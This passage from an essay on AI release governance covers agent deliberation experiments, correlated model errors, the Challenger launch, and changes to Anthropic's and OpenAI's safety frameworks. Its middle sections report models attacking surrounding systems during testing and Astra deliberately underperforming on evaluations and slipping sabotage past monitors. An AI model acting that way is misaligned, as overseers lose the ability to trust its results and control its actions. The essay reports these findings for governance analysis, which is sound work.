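Other fixes worked much better. When Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of Faulmüller's students, by contrast, stuck to their first opinion. GPT-4.1 also reached 80 per cent with a gentler procedure, in which agents spent two rounds giving one or two facts each and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty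 before voting.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) automated the role of the chair. Their system tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether they are repeating themselves. It then prompts an agent to challenge the favoured option, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or calls on an agent that has said little. Across 12 models, the best version averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, rose from 43 to 100 per cent.

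Babu and colleagues then removed each kind of intervention, one at a time. Accuracy fell most when they removed the calls on quiet agents, and only modestly when they removed the challenges. A human chair cannot copy the whole system, which tries out several possible next steps before choosing one, but she can easily ask the person who has spoken least for a fact that nobody has mentioned. It would be worth testing whether asking this helps people as much as it helps models.

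Most labs would do better to give one model the whole file, which is simpler than building a committee of AI agents that each see part of the evidence. The model could compare the testers' logs with the red-team report, the summary and the slide, and list every fact in the logs that counts against release but is missing from the slide. A person can check such a list in a few minutes, though it will omit any anomaly that nobody wrote down. The model is better used to find facts for the committee than to vote, because its high scores on puzzles with one right answer are weak evidence of how well it would weigh a 5 per cent bypass rate against the benefits of a release.

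### Why five copies are not five reviewers

Running the same model five times does not produce five independent opinions. The copies share the same training, so they tend to share the same blind spots, and their answers differ mostly because of chance or differently worded instructions.

Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of serious flaws. Five reviewers who each missed 30 per cent independently would all miss the same flaw with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.2 per cent. But suppose that 20 per cent of flaws are of a kind that this model never recognises, and that it misses one in eight of the rest by chance. A single copy still misses 30 per cent in total (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). The probability that all five copies miss a flaw is now

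0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^5 = 0.20002

The four extra copies reduce the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent, and another hundred would hardly reduce it further. A committee that mistook the five approvals for independent judgements would still see them as strong evidence. Letting the copies talk to each other may not help, because Babu and colleagues note that discussion can amplify errors that agents share.

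Using models from different companies helps, but these models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a large number of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A mixture is still better than copies of one model, because in Babu and colleagues' experiments, groups of strong models from different families generally gained the most from a controlled discussion.

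A lab that uses a closely related model to review a new one may also miss flaws that the two share. If training has made both models flatter users, the reviewer may not flag flattery as a flaw. A shared tendency to deceive would be worse, because the reviewer might leave evidence out of its review.

Labs can measure how much a second reviewer, human or model, adds. They can give both reviewers files from past decisions, including some with flaws that were discovered later, and count how many flaws each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 30 per cent and their misses are independent, both will miss about 9 per cent. If both miss 25 per cent, the second reviewer raises the share of flaws caught only from 70 to 75 per cent, and the lab should look for one who makes different mistakes.

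## Keeping the standard of proof steady from one release to the next

A committee can agree that a model is safe enough to release while applying a weaker test than it did a year earlier. The standard of proof covers what must be shown before a release and who must show it. It can weaken over a dozen decisions that each look reasonable, and members who compare each release with the last one will hardly notice. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where the standard weakened over four years and the burden of proof was then reversed in one evening.

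### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. Cold rubber springs back slowly. When the company squeezed a ring and released it at 75°F (24°C), the ring took 2.4 seconds to press against the metal again. At 50°F (10°C), it had not done so after ten minutes.

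That evening the engineers presented their case by telephone to managers at two NASA centres. The joints had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch, and hot gas had left more soot behind the first ring than on any other flight. The engineers expected the joints to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

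NASA's managers replied that the data were inconclusive, because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said that he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against it.

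Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw it was making no difference. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. When a NASA manager asked everyone on the line whether they had anything to add, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

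Boisjoly told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that his side had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. In a normal review, the contractor had to prove that a launch was safe. No shuttle had flown at 29°F, so nobody could prove either, and reversing the standard allowed a launch that the usual standard would have stopped.

The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. The discussion covered only flights with ring damage, an error similar to studying only fiascos. Before Challenger, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights and found damage in the booster joints on seven, including all four of the coldest flights. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven was 35/8,855, or about 0.4 per cent. This calculation is easier to think of after the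 accident, but Thiokol and NASA already had the records needed to do it.

### Pressure to agree, or habit

Several of the symptoms of groupthink that Janis described appear here. Hardy put pressure on the dissenters, the engineers fell silent at the end, and the managers on the call took silence for agreement. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), drawing on NASA's archives and interviews with participants. In her account, the managers mostly followed the rules. They demanded numbers because that was normal in flight reviews, and they did not tell their superiors because the procedures did not require it. She traced the failure to earlier decisions about the rings. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach them at all. When gas damaged one on the second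 shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers investigated, calculated a safety margin and accepted the damage. They did the same when they found more. In 1985, after gas had burned right through a ring, NASA imposed a formal block on further launches, which Mulloy then waived before every flight.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so "erosion was a clue that something was wrong" and not a basis for calculating a safety margin.

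Vaughan's reading explains more. Pressure on one evening cannot account for four years of accepting damaged rings. The people on the call were also a poor example of a cohesive group, since they worked for a customer and a supplier in three different places, and the dissenters argued openly for hours. Still, Thiokol was negotiating its next contract with that customer, and Lund did change his recommendation after a manager pressured him. Vaughan's explanation also comes from a single case whose outcome she knew, and it would have looked less convincing if the rings had held.

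The two readings imply different precautions. If pressure was the cause, a secret ballot of the engineers might have saved the crew. If habit was the cause, the best time to act was in 1981 or 1985, when everybody was calm and the damage still looked strange.

### Evidence beyond the case studies

Most research on the normalization of deviance consists of accident histories. The second well-known case, also at NASA, is the Columbia accident. Investigators found that insulating foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 shuttle missions with usable pictures, and NASA had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Like Janis's fiascos, these cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they leave out the anomalies that engineers rightly learned to ignore.

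In an experiment for *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, some of them NASA staff, to judge a manager who had cut corners on a spacecraft project. His decisions were identical in every version, but participants rated him almost as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses took greater risks because the danger felt smaller to them.

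A few harmless warnings are weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks ring damage is equally likely to be harmless or to give each damaged flight a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Even if the damage is dangerous, seven damaged flights would all return safely 48 per cent of the time (0.9^7). Seven safe returns therefore only raise the odds that the damage is harmless from even to about two to one, and the engineer should still put the chance of disaster on the next damaged flight at about 3 per cent.

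The wording of a near-miss report seems to affect how careful its readers are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in 2012 that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became less careful, while those who thought of it as one that almost happened took more precautions. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern among American airlines between 1990 and 2007, which became safer after near misses with obvious danger but not after those without clear warnings. A lab could therefore record that a bypass "would have given an attacker a working exploit", and not only that testers found it in time.

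There is less evidence on the gradual part of Vaughan's idea. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh and colleagues found that people cheated more for a large reward when the rewards for cheating had grown gradually than when the large one came suddenly. Cheating for money is quite different from making an honest engineering judgement, so this is only suggestive. Small increases do compound, however. If a committee accepts 10 per cent more remaining risk at each release than at the one before, which is too little to argue about, it will be accepting about three times as much after 12 releases (1.1^12). It can guard against this by comparing each model with a fixed reference release as well as with the latest one.

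A committee that has relaxed its standard may also keep it relaxed because admitting the mistake is unpleasant. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In Barry Staw's original 1976 experiment, business students divided development money between two parts of a company. Students whose own first choice had done badly gave that part about $13 million of the $20 million available in the next round, while other students gave roughly $9 million. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of 166 samples by Sleesman and colleagues, supports several causes, including personal responsibility for the first decision and the resources already spent. Most of the studies used imaginary investments, but Staw, Barsade and Koput found something similar in 132 Californian banks, which were quicker to recognise bad loans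 after senior managers had left.

This is a reason to have someone who did not approve the last release help approve the next one. OpenAI could replace one or two members of its Safety Advisory Group each year when their terms end, if it can find equally good specialists.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards in place once a model reached a certain level of ability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not provide them. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to pause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI comparison, that the company kept all its existing safeguards. The stronger safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security against theft by a hostile state, became recommendations for the whole industry.

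Anthropic had already loosened the promise once. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

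Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company probably could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

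Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewriting, gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and help less careful rivals. He also says that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also argues that it was better to change the rules early and openly than to drop them when they first applied.

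Critics consider this a broken promise. One wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He says they dismissed his warning that they could not achieve the security it implied. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reporting, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. But they came to find the change more defensible than they had at first, because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

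Karnofsky's point about pressure applies to any committee. If triggering a rule has severe consequences and the measurement is vague, a committee can lower its standard of proof when it makes the measurement, where outsiders cannot see the change. A rule with milder consequences may produce more honest assessments, but an honest statement that the risk is high achieves little if the company can publish it and carry on. Readers can test Karnofsky's view by checking whether Anthropic discloses crossed thresholds and risks taken more readily in its new Risk Reports than in its earlier assessments. If the new reports are just as reassuring, the company will have given up the promise without becoming more candid.

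### OpenAI reaches a level it had no rules for

OpenAI's risk limit for releases has risen too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, and that its April 2025 framework allowed it to release even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The two limits are not directly comparable because the older one applied to the risk left after safeguards.

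The 2025 framework lists no safeguards for Critical models and instead requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that time, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and in August 2026 the company needed one within days.

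| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did about Astra and similar models |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in training its latest models; kept its largest planned run and many Astra jobs on hold; promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
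| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with a safety report |
| 28 September | Published early guidelines for safety documentation during training |
| 9 November | Announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards from training to public release |

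The pauses were real and took substantial resources. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing its own model over cyber risks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike NASA and Thiokol, OpenAI also put the burden of proof in the right place on 7 August, when it acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold.

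It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It halted some development while it wrote the new controls, and carried on with the work that met them. A defender can say that the company did specify the safeguards the rule requires, but late. Not For Private Gain replies that the framework was supposed to be ready before any model reached this level, and that the measures were "improvised at the moment of need". The group is right about the order of events. Within 25 days, OpenAI both wrote the standard for its most dangerous model and found that the model met it. The group also points out that the instruction to halt is missing from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the one California can fine the company for breaking.

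The safeguards improved on two tests. OpenAI built the first from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra did so in none. In the second test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

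OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports one result that went the other way: Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI disclosed this prominently and argued that Astra is better behaved overall. That may well justify the release, but if the next model is slightly harder to monitor than Astra, the change will look small, so the committee should compare that model with Sol as well.

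By late autumn OpenAI had published a good deal about its practices but was still working on the rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said that a framework was in progress. The company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The latest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models offline, stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within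 35 seconds. These controls are useful, but they do not establish how much evidence a committee needs to release the next Critical model.

### Telling drift from learning

Labs have to change their rules, because nobody in 2023 could have written good ones for the models of 2026. A committee therefore needs to tell whether a change has improved the standard or weakened it. Three questions help. Did someone write the change before the result it affects? Does the change rest on new evidence? Would the committee have accepted a change in the opposite direction on evidence of the same quality?

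Committees should apply these questions more strictly to changes that loosen a rule than to changes that tighten one. Mulloy could have asked Thiokol the first question, since its 53°F limit was a new rule written the night before a launch. But a mistaken limit would have delayed NASA by a few days, whereas the mistaken launch killed seven people. OpenAI's August controls also came after the result that prompted them. They need no further defence as extra precautions, but they deserve more suspicion as proof that Astra was ready for release.

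A less noticed part of Anthropic's February revision is a good example. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the company replaced it with one it had previously used to define the next level up, which is that a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

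Earlier that month, Anthropic had needed its staff survey to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold. The change came after a model had got close to that threshold but before the company had declared that any model had crossed it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so the survey cannot have prompted the whole revision. Outsiders cannot tell when the new threshold went into the draft, but a dated draft would show this.

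The survey was new evidence that people could not agree on what the old threshold meant. That is a good reason to make the threshold clearer, but no reason to raise it. A doubling in the pace of progress may not be any easier to measure than the work of a junior colleague.

If someone had used the same muddled survey to argue for a lower threshold, such as a model that does half of a junior researcher's job, that stricter proposal would probably have been much harder to get accepted. Anthropic did accept burdensome changes on ambiguous evidence in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. But those safeguards were manageable, and Karnofsky describes strong pressure in the other direction with the higher thresholds.

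The change does not cleanly pass any of the three tests. It looks like a reasonable clarification combined with a loosening that the evidence does not support. To its credit, Anthropic surveyed staff about the old threshold again in April, after dropping it. It could also have applied both rules to the next two or three models and published both verdicts, so that readers could see which decisions the new rule changed.

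The timing of the decision to remove the promise to pause is easier to defend, since Karnofsky had proposed a new policy a year earlier and no model had yet triggered a pause. But the decision had less new evidence behind it. Karnofsky himself writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and at least one critic had said for years that the security goals were out of reach.

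A committee can make these questions much easier to answer by logging every change to its rules, with the date of the first draft, the test results its members had seen by then and the name of the person who proposed the change. Waivers belong in the same log, because a rule that has been waived five times in a row no longer restrains the committee, even if it formally remains in force, as NASA's block on launches did until the day Challenger flew.

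## Deciding who can stop a release

Consistent rules don't help if someone releases a model without applying them, or if an executive hears the committee's objection and releases the model anyway. Better discussion wouldn't solve either problem. It matters more who has the power to stop a release and whether that person can check what managers tell them.

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, took the company to trial in 2026, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission. Former employees and directors testified about models that skipped safety review or nearly did.

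### Going around the review

Before OpenAI had its present committees, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review frontier models before they were first released or used in other products, and applied the processes to several models, including GPT-4.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted people to get used to following the process before models became more powerful. Microsoft at first denied that its tests in India had used GPT-4, but in June 2024 it confirmed to The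 New York Times that Bing had tried out an early version without the board's prior review.

Nobody had asked the Deployment Safety Board about this model, so the board did not misjudge it. Microsoft had a working copy and could switch it on without approval. A lab could close this gap with a technical lock that stops its systems from serving a model to users until the committee has recorded its approval. Any partner with its own copy would need the same lock.

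The second case is less clear. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. She sent the model to the safety board to be safe.

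Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same model, with no safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. If it was the same model, his claim conflicts with the testimony of Murati, one of the witnesses most critical of Altman. Altman said under cross-examination that he did not think he had misled people in business, DW reports.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that someone proposed an exemption and that the model went to the board, but the claim that Altman lied depends on her account of two conversations. The jury's verdict for OpenAI, reported in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), does not settle whether Altman lied, because the jury was deciding Musk's legal claims.

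Whoever is right, the review went ahead because one executive made an extra call. A busier or more trusting executive might not have made it. A lab can avoid relying on such luck by requiring the committee to approve, in a signed document, every exemption from its review.

### Overseers who depend on what they are told

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, a stronger power than a veto over a release, but they struggled to find out what was happening. Altman told them in winter 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT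 had launched (Fortune, 2024).

Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that she and other directors had doubted whether the information they received let them make informed decisions. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so they have a reason to portray his conduct unfavorably. Dismissing him was the strongest power the directors had, but the employees sided with him and he returned within days.

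David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour to testify, argued that a board should not tolerate a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. He was right about this, because a harmless outcome would be little evidence that skipping the review was safe, just as the shuttle's earlier successful flights were little evidence that its O-rings were safe.

### What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do

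Altman sat on the first version of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024. That September, the company replaced it with a committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Engadget reported that the new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware backed this power in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. In return, OpenAI agreed that the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, could require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

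Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. Not For Private Gain quotes him as adding that the committee's requests for more data had held up other releases, and reports that he said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a safety committee at a frontier lab can affect a launch. The reported lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee has so far asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing the length of each delay, what the committee wanted to know and whether the company had already promised a launch date.

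The committee has limited means of checking what it hears. Its members are part-time directors, and there were four of them when Fortune (2025) described the committee. Kolter said then that their remit ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with oversight, although the nonprofit has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

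Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The committee can presumably question them, but they work for the company it oversees. If four members each gave ten hours a week, which is generous for a part-time director, the committee would work about one hour for every 200 the safety staff work. Its members therefore have to rely on others to choose what they see. Even two or three analysts who answered only to the committee and could open the test logs themselves would reduce that dependence.

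Critics also object that the nonprofit and the company have nearly the same directors. For a long time, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that this leaves nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards. Some directors also have business interests at stake. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors appointed in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Adam D'Angelo, who was on the safety committee when it was reconstituted in 2024, holds shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

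Christiano's appointment improves the committee's expertise, and he is willing to criticize OpenAI publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's decisions are unpublished and do not yet meet that standard.

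It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The scope matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and a committee that can halt a release but not an experiment could not have stopped it, even with perfect information. Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive the company's planned stock market flotation.

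### Advice or a veto

A lab can give the final decision on a release to its executives, a committee or, in principle, outsiders, although under current arrangements outsiders can only examine and report.

| Design | Example | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that advises the chief executive | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend that the company hold a model back | An executive can overrule it |
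| Committee with a veto | The board's Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI | Halt a release | It may know too little to use the power well |
| Outside assessors with inside access | METR at Anthropic; four organisations at OpenAI | Look for themselves and publish | They can warn, but not stop |

An advisory committee is fast, and it leaves the decision with people who know the business and are accountable for it. It can work well when executives want to hear bad news. Axios reported that when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, it also voluntarily told the White House that the release would be delayed. But an advisory committee offers no protection if executives are unwilling to listen. A lab can make overruling the committee harder without forbidding it by requiring the chief executive to explain any disagreement in writing and send the explanation to the board, with the committee's recommendation,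 before the release.

A veto gives stronger protection, but there are serious arguments against it. It will delay some safe models, including ones that would have helped people. The people who hold it may understand the evidence less well than the employees they overrule. And executives may take less care over a model if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

The benefit of the delays depends on what the committee can see. In a hypothetical case, executives consider 100 releases, five of which would be dangerous. They stop four of those five and mistakenly hold back 10 per cent of the safe ones, so they approve one dangerous model and about 86 safe ones. A committee with a veto then reviews everything they approved and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the safe models, causing about nine more delays. If the committee has its own access to the evidence and an 80 per cent chance of catching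 the dangerous model, the lab accepts about 11 needless delays for each dangerous release the committee prevents. If the committee sees only the summary that misled the executives and has a 20 per cent chance, the lab accepts about 43.

Eleven delays of a few weeks are worth accepting to prevent the deaths of thousands of people. With 43 delays, executives would have good reason to complain and would probably start looking for ways around the committee. The numbers are invented, but a lab that grants a veto without access to the evidence probably gets most of the drawbacks of a veto and little of the benefit.

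The worry about responsibility has some experimental support. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants divide money unfairly themselves or hand the decision to someone else. When the second person made the unfair choice, those who lost out mostly punished that person and largely spared the one who had delegated. A chief executive could similarly point to the committee's approval after a disaster. The remedy is to require the chief executive's approval for every release in addition to the committee's.

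A veto also gives executives a reason to pressure the people who hold it. Thiokol had something close to a veto on the night before the Challenger launch, but gave way when NASA's managers pressured it. A veto is much less effective if its holder needs the goodwill of the people it would be used against.

### Whether independence improves decisions

The usual answer to that kind of pressure is to choose people who do not depend on the company. Research on company boards gives this less support than one might expect. Dan Dalton and colleagues combined 54 studies in a 1998 meta-analysis and found practically no relationship between the share of outside directors and a company's financial performance. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black studied 934 large American companies and found that those doing badly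 tended to add independent directors but did not do better as a result.

Accounting fraud is a closer comparison to safety failures than profit is, since a director who stops a dangerous product may well reduce profit. In a 1996 study, Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not, and found more outside directors on the boards of the companies without fraud. Having an audit committee made no significant difference. The study cannot rule out that honest companies are more likely to appoint outside directors in the first place.

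*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, is the most useful of these studies for a lab. After the Enron scandal, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors, which makes it easier to tell whether the directors caused later changes in performance. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the business and worsened where they could not, which suggests why the average effect is close to zero. Outsiders at a frontier lab will clearly struggle to get information unless the lab makes an effort to help them, because much of the evidence is secret and takes a specialist to read.

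Money is more clearly linked to how expert panels vote. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined the votes of almost 1,400 members of the FDA's drug panels. Members without financial ties voted for the company's drug 52 per cent of the time, and members with ties only to that company did so 63 per cent of the time. Among those who had served on the company's advisory board, 84 per cent of votes were in its favour. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. Companies may seek out experts who already like their products, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind.

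These biases rarely seem to have decided the outcome. In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes from 76 FDA meetings without the members who had conflicts of interest. The results were usually less favourable to the drug, but the majority never switched sides.

This should not reassure a lab much, because only some of the FDA's panellists had ties to the company, whereas every member of a lab's internal committee may hold shares in the lab. If five members vote independently and each has a 52 per cent chance of approving a model, a majority approves it 54 per cent of the time. If a shared bias raises each member's chance to 63 per cent, a majority approves it 73 per cent of the time. The same bias in only one member would barely change the result.

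The strongest evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited them. In an experiment with 473 plants, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of the plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered compared with the checks.

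A change in the bond market better isolates the effect of who pays. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's before the change, and that the difference disappeared afterward (*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, 2012).

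Independence therefore seems to help most when someone other than the company chooses and pays the reviewer, and the reviewer can see the evidence directly. An outside director who reads the company's summaries may have neither advantage.

### Outsiders with a desk inside

Outside testers have long been able to try a model before release. OpenAI, for example, has given them early versions since GPT-4. But they see only the model, so they cannot tell whether anyone was monitoring the last training run or what the engineers said about an odd result.

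Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire started in November, and each works within an agreed scope. They also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

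These are better terms than outsiders had months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), labs showed METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. A company with that right can shape a report by keeping facts out of it, even if it never asks for a false statement.

Access helps an assessor find faults. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The review exposed the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. METR (2026) published both the original and the updated review, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its report along similar lines.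 METR also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. There is evidence that bank examiners limit risk-taking. When a regional supervisor of American savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, it lost most of its examiners, and John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the banks it oversaw then took more risk. But bank examiners report to an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR reports to the public. Neither company's published terms allow an assessor to stop a release.

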